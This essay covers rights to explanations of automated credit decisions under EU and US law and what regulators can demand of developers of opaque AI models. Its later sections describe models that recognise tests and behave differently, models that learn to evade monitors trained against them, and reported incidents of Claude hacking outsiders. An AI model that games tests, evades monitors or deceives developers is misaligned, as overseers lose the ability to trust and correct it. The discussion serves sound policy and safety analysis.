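The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

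The court rejected Wachter and Mittelstadt's reading of the law but accepted something very close to the counterfactuals that they and Russell had recommended. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful as well as plausible. If the agency told CK about one calculation but the operator relied on the result of another, the explanation wouldn't satisfy the judgment, however clear it was.

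The two demands are in some tension. "Procedure and principles" sounds like a description of how the system reached its output, and perhaps nobody can give one briefly for a large network. A counterfactual avoids the problem by describing only how the output depends on the inputs. The Court didn't say that this would be enough for every system, so a company that can't say anything about how its model reaches its outputs is taking a legal risk.

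The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court decided that a company must show any information it claims is protected to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person can see. This rules out laws like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Lenders can't easily avoid these duties by buying scores from someone else. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, explains that in the 2023 SCHUFA case the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But a score that plays only a small part in a decision made by a person may still fall outside the rule.

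Regulators have started to enforce the GDPR's limits on automated decisions with large fines. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links these limits to an €825 million fine on Uber. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes what may be the same case without naming the company. According to that article, an online platform deactivated people's accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without human assessment, and 171 people complained. The decision in the case could still be appealed when the article was written.

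### New rights in 2026, and one with an unclear start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by also covering decisions in which a person has the final say. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but fraud detection doesn't. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

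It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them. Read literally, the text means the right has applied since August 2026.

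However, the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so the right doesn't apply to any. The Polish newspaper site Dziennik.pl, in *Algorytm odmówił pracy, kredytu lub świadczenia* (2026), treats December 2027 as the relevant date and advises readers to rely on privacy and credit law until then. That advice is sensible, though the literal reading is at least arguable.

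Tech Policy Press reports that systems already on the market before the new deadlines don't have to comply unless someone changes them significantly, an exemption the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called a loophole. Unlike many of the Act's other duties, Article 86 also isn't on the list of provisions whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Member states still have to set penalties for breaches of the Act in general.

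The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, may matter to borrowers sooner than better-known laws. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and to a review of the decision. Ana could use these rights even if a bank employee had made the final decision.

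### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

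The reasons must be ones the lender used, but they can be very short. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Ana's bank could write only "length of employment" or "income". The commentary also lets lenders choose reasons by comparing an applicant either with people who just passed or with all applicants. These two comparisons gave Ana different lists. She can therefore check the reasons American law requires for errors, but they may not show her what to do next.

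In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in published guidance that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms, and that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its model is too opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew this document on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew guidance from 2023 in which it warned lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form if those reasons didn't match the real ones.

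Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the law or the regulation that it interpreted. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Regulation B did change on 21 July 2026, but none of the three major changes listed by the law firm Husch Blackwell removes the duty to give reasons. They concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes. A lender with an opaque model still has to find out why it refused someone, although the regulator no longer says so as plainly.

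### Using only models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders, courts and hospitals should make high-stakes decisions with models people can read, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A simpler model that imitates an opaque one must be wrong somewhere, because if the two always agreed, nobody would need the opaque one. In Ana's case, the two-part rule about income and time in a job misled her only because the bank decided applications with a different model. If the bank had used the rule itself, the rule would have been a perfectly faithful explanation.

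For data that comes in a table of meaningful factors, such as age or debt, the evidence suggests that readable models are often only very slightly less accurate than opaque ones, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, a secret program for predicting reoffending, was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. In a competition to explain an opaque model of credit risk, Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and reported that its accuracy was within one percentage point of that of their best opaque models.

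One percentage point of accuracy can still matter, since a lender that decides on a million applications would make 10,000 more mistakes. But people can find errors more easily in a readable model, and those errors may not show up in the usual accuracy tests.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple weighted formula. But another model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them especially intensive care. The researchers worried that the neural network had learned the same pattern and would recommend sending such patients home, so they decided not to use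 the network.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up one readable curve for each factor, plus a few for pairs of factors. It scored about 86%, slightly better than an opaque model made of many decision trees. Doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it. This suggests that readable models scored nine points lower in the 1990s partly because good readable methods were lacking.

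Rudin's argument is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Gao and colleagues found that making language models readable still takes much more computation. For a decision like Ana's, though, a lender that wants to use an opaque model should at least have to show that it tried a readable one and measured the difference.

### Proven accuracy instead of explanation

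Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't require AI systems to be explainable. Doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. In his view, a treatment is justified when careful testing shows it is safe and effective, and convincing explanations have often turned out to be wrong.

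A heart trial published in 1991 supports him. In it, 63 of 755 patients who took one of two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that doctors associated with sudden death, so it had seemed obvious that they would save lives.

The pneumonia case is a possible objection to London's view, because a readable model revealed the danger. He can reply that nobody had tested the network for the job in question. It accurately predicted who would die under the usual care, but the job was to decide who could safely receive less care. A proper trial would have exposed the problem, though inspecting a readable model was much cheaper and put no patients at risk.

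His argument works less well for loans. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it refused would have done so. It can therefore count its bad loans but not its mistaken refusals, which are the mistakes that harm applicants like Ana. It could estimate them by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, but that would cost money. Proven accuracy also doesn't help an applicant whose record is wrong, since a model that is right 99% of the time can still refuse her because of a debt she doesn't have.

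### Why institutions might owe people an explanation

According to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, people may be owed an explanation even when a system is accurate. In *The Right to Explanation* she bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their own interests when dealing with institutions that have power over them. They need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and how an institution applied them so they can object to mistakes or unfair treatment.

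This explains why Ana has a claim even if the refusal was correct. Without an explanation, she can't tell whether to pay off her debt, correct her record, complain about the rule or apply elsewhere. The same reasoning limits what the bank has to tell her, because she needs to know the rules and what caused her refusal, but not every weight in the model.

If Ana is given an explanation, she would notice at once that the bank has her debt wrong, while auditors checking the system would probably never notice. Auditors would be much better at finding discrimination, which may be visible only across thousands of decisions, and one could argue for paying them instead because most people lack the time and knowledge to advocate for themselves. A counterfactual also takes the rule for granted. It can show Ana that 18 more months in her job would have been enough, but it gives her no reason to think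 that a bank should consider time in a job. If she wants to challenge the rule itself, people at the bank, not the model, have to justify it.

### Whether machines should have to explain more than people

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than they hold each other. Judges and loan officers explain their decisions by giving reasons, such as an applicant's large debt, and nobody asks them which neurons were active. Zerilli and colleagues thought the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for a machine, and that demanding details of its internal workings sets a standard no human decision-maker could meet. The experiments on confabulation also showed that the reasons people give are often false.

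Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a higher standard for machines is sometimes justified, for example in automated transport. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist, and the explanation is that the car "believed" the road was clear. That might be enough for a human driver, because people know roughly how drivers come to miss things, but it leaves out what the car's manufacturer needs to know to prevent the next crash, such as which pattern in the image caused the error. Every car that runs the same software could have the same fault.

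This seems right for finding and fixing faults, but that doesn't mean each affected person needs the technical details. An investigator should be able to examine the car's network, while an injured cyclist mostly needs to know what went wrong and who is responsible. Zerilli and colleagues' standard is more convincing for explanations to individuals than for investigations.

The law already contains double standards for human and automated decisions. The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when a machine made the decision alone, so an applicant refused by a bank clerk could get less information than one refused by a program. That is hard to defend if the point is to let people contest decisions, because a clerk can also misread a debt. American lenders, by contrast, must give reasons whether a person or a program makes the decision.

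A better reason to hold automated decisions to a higher standard is that explanations of them are easier to check. A bank can rerun its model with different inputs to see whether the decision would change, while a clerk can only guess what they would have decided.

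## What regulators can require of developers whose systems nobody fully understands

A regulator can ask for much more than a borrower who has been refused a loan can, because it can employ experts and look at confidential material. But it can't get a complete account of how a large language model reaches its answers, because the developer doesn't have one. A law requiring such an account would ban every large model if courts applied it strictly, and would otherwise leave regulators to accept a weaker standard that no legislature had chosen.

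Developers can easily meet requirements to disclose how they trained and tested a system, keep records and report incidents. Requirements to give outsiders access and monitor a model's reasoning are harder to meet, but possible. Developers can provide a verified explanation of how a model works only for narrow behaviours, mostly in small models.

### Disclosure, records and incident reports

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to meet, because developers already know how they trained a model, which tests they ran and where it failed. These facts help a buyer decide whether a system suits a job. A hospital should know if nobody tested a diagnostic system on children. But developers can list only the limits that somebody has found. For example, nobody would have listed Llama's mistake about which month comes twenty months after October before someone asked it that question. A regulator can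 check disclosed results by having someone else repeat the tests, preferably with new questions that can't have been in the model's training data.

Developers and their customers can also record what went into a system, what came out and what an agent did with its tools. After an accident, these records show the sequence of events but not why the system acted as it did. Investigators can learn much more if the developer has also kept the exact version of the model, because they can rerun the case, change one detail and see whether the output changes. They can also recompute the activations, apart from small differences between machines, and study them years later with better tools, so records that nobody can interpret today may still be worth keeping. To check that the records are complete, a regulator could send the system test requests and later ask for the matching entries. The main drawback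 is the loss of privacy, since the records would include users' conversations.

Regulators can use incident reports to learn about problems that testing missed. However, a developer can report only what it notices, so one that watches its systems less carefully will have fewer incidents to report. Regulators can compare the reports with complaints from users and information from employees, but it is still hard to tell whether a short list of incidents reflects few problems or poor monitoring.

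A report can also give the wrong cause for an incident. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin says that in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the statement back. Logs alone may not show which explanation is right, but researchers can correct the configuration and rerun the task. If the model still attacks, the configuration can't be the whole cause.

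### Outside evaluators and monitors

An outside evaluator can look for problems that the developer missed or had reasons not to look for. How much the evaluator finds depends on their access to the system. With only a chat window, they can test its answers. With the weights, they can also read and change its activations. With the training data, they might find faults like the mismatched translations that made early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. But outside evaluators use the same imperfect tools as developers, so a clean report means only that they found no problems with those tools in the time they had.

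Regulators could test the evaluators too, by planting a fault in a model and seeing which of them find it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such an exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). One team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to identify the problem. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

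A regulator could also require developers to monitor a model's written reasoning and its activations while it works. Monitors can catch behaviour that never appeared in tests, sometimes before it does harm. But models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and the tools that read activations are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Using both kinds of monitor helps, though perhaps less than hoped. Suppose one misses 20% of harmful actions and the other misses 30%. Together they miss only 6% if their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as 20% if they fail on the same difficult cases.

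To check compliance, outsiders could plant harmful behaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. The regulator should also ask whether the developer used the monitors' verdicts in training, because a model rewarded for passing a monitor may learn to evade it without behaving any better.

### What a verified explanation would have to do

A verified explanation of a mechanism would be the most useful thing a regulator could get, because it could be used to predict what a model will do in untested situations. On a very small scale, Gao and colleagues used their account of a bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes on long lists. A regulator could apply the same standard by having the developer describe the mechanism behind a behaviour and having outsiders test the description's predictions on inputs and interventions the developer hadn't seen.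 Even a correct explanation would cover only that behaviour, so knowing how a model counts brackets would not show whether it might attack a computer system.

Without such tests, a company could meet a duty to explain with any story the regulator found plausible. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God", but that might later turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no logical connection to God. A company could have submitted the original label in good faith. If it needed an explanation to get permission to sell a model, it would also have a reason to choose the method that gave the neatest one. Regulators could reduce this pressure by accepting "we don't know" as an answer, then requiring closer monitoring or limiting what the model may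 do.

In June 2026 the researchers Horvitz and West called for benchmarks and tools to help people understand AI systems. This seems a better starting point than a legal duty to explain. A benchmark could use models whose mechanisms are known, including small networks like the one that adds modulo 113 and larger models with planted faults, and score each explanation method by how much of the mechanism it recovers. Regulators could then specify how good an explanation has to be. A method that finds planted faults might still miss mechanisms that ordinary training produces, but the benchmark would at least rule out methods that fail when the answer is known.

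### Where current law falls on this scale

None of the main European and American laws requires a developer to explain a model's internal workings:

| Demand | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Instructions for customers, including known limits | Documents for regulators and customers, summary of training data | Safety framework and risk summaries | As California | As California |
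| Records of use | Automatic logs | No | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | For the most powerful models | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside access | Regulators can demand documents and data | The Commission can evaluate models | Developer describes its use of outsiders | As California | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Monitoring of reasoning or activations | No | No | No | No | No |
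| Verified explanation of mechanisms | No | No | No | No | No |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that systems be understandable in its rules for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring. *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble, mentions concerns about opacity and calls for designs that let deployers, the organisations using a system, understand how it works. The binding text requires less. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* (2026), a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, foreseeable risks and any circumstances known to affect its performance. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

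The Act separately requires developers to document a high-risk system's general logic. A developer could probably meet this requirement by describing the network's design and training, but that description wouldn't show what procedure the network learned.

The EU's postponement of high-risk rules to December 2027 also covers these duties. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes part of the difficulty to delays in technical standards, which give companies practical ways to comply. Mandating explanations soon could run into the same problem, since there is even less agreement about how to judge them.

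The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025, although models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The required documents cover what the model is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters, "as applicable". If "parameters" means weights, no developer could explain the relevance of each one in a model with a trillion, and "as applicable" presumably means they don't have to. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's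 AI Office.

The three American state laws are very similar. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and impose the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

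All three laws treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident if the model did it to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The laws let developers decide how to look for this behaviour, and a developer that doesn't monitor for it may never have anything to report. The laws mention model weights mainly as something to protect from theft or tampering.

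The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

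However, the auditor verifies only that a company complies with the law, and the law's most important requirement is that the company follow the framework it wrote. If a company has promised to read 1,000 transcripts of its model's reasoning each month, an auditor can confirm that it read them, but doesn't have to decide whether 1,000 is enough. The audit still improves on California's approach, which gives outsiders much less to check a company's account against. The fines are modest for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be fined.

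The state laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption is sensible, because nobody could discuss an uncertain technology honestly if every mistake were illegal. But it also means the ban would do little about wrong explanations that companies sincerely believe.

Congress could override much of this. Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law, and he doubts it would have been better than no bill. The Illinois act already lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent audits.

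### What became of Amodei's targets

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI's growing abilities. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan likely to find many kinds of problem in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worried that interpretability might come too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

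Despite this urgency, he opposed making companies run such scans, because the practice was so undeveloped that nobody knew what a law should require. He suggested making companies disclose their safety practices instead, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. California passed a disclosure law five months later, although its list of required topics doesn't include interpretability.

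The goal of detecting most problems by 2027 looks unlikely to be met, since Anthropic's own interpretability team doesn't yet trust its monitors as a primary line of defence. But the team's turn towards practical tools could still bring the goal closer, because detecting most problems doesn't require a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It is too early to judge the longer bet, which runs to between 2030 and 2035.

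Amodei's policy proposals have changed more than his timetable has. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November 2026 Amodei wanted companies to assess risks before training new frontier models or using them internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, independent evaluators would have access similar to employees', and regulators could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable. He had moved from proposing disclosure to proposing outside access and giving regulators power to act on the results. None of his five principles would require developers to explain how a model works. This is consistent with his earlier objection, since evaluators can already run tests and inspect safety practices.

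### Whether deployment should wait for understanding

Some people think developers shouldn't release powerful systems they don't understand. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that not understanding how it works is no excuse. Amodei accepts part of this. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful systems work. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, partly because democracies with a lead of one or two years could spend some of that time on interpretability before going further.

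A general rule of this kind would be too broad, because it would delay a model that suggests recipes as well as one that controls a power station. It would also be unnecessary where people can check the output by other means. For example, mathematicians can accept a proof that Lean has checked without understanding how a model found it.

The case for waiting until we understand a system is much stronger when a mistake would be severe, hard to reverse, and impossible to catch in time, as with an agent that can act on critical systems faster than people can review its actions. Even then, a rule would have to specify how much understanding is enough. Developers could meet the standard next year if it required only a few successful predictions, but could never meet it if it required knowing every element of the process.

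### Testing without understanding: the comparison with drugs

Others think that testing a system's behaviour is enough. As London pointed out, regulators approve drugs whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that they are safe and effective. On this view, regulators should judge AI models the same way.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the patients resemble those who will take the drug. The same calculation works for a model if a certain behaviour never appears in 3,000 test conversations, provided the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Drug trials also assume that the drug will have the same effects later, but a model, unlike a drug, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

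Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99.9% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only one test in 20,000 on average. If they ran 3,000 tests, they would have an 86% chance of seeing none at all. Running many more tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it usually knows it is being tested, rather than how it behaves in real tasks.

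*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost its perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested. Even if part of the change was a side effect of the suppression, the original score is hard to rely on. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. One might learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable.

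Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better comparison than drugs. Their software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. American regulators said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The software didn't detect this behavioural test, so the researchers could see that something was wrong without reading the code.

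To apply that to AI systems, evaluators can base tests on real tasks, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and developers can keep monitoring after release. This is harder than testing cars, because a car's software checks a few fixed signals, while a capable model may detect almost anything artificial about a test. Volkswagen's engineers also knew what they had written, so investigators could question them and look for the relevant code. If training led a model to behave differently during tests, there might be nobody to question. Checking its activations for signs of test recognition would then give useful evidence that behaviour alone can't, even with imperfect tools.

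The drug comparison therefore works better for some systems than for others. There is no obvious reason a network that only reads X-rays would behave differently in a trial than in ordinary use, so a good clinical trial may be enough. For an agent that can tell when people are testing it, good test results are weaker evidence, and regulators should also want monitoring and access to the model's internals.

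People who use the comparison with drugs to argue against requiring explanations should also accept the other rules that apply to drugs. A drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a drug, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards. A drug also stays the same, whereas developers often update their models. Under the three state laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval after publishing summaries of its own risk assessments. Treating AI models like drugs would mean much stricter rules, even if developers never had to explain how their models work.
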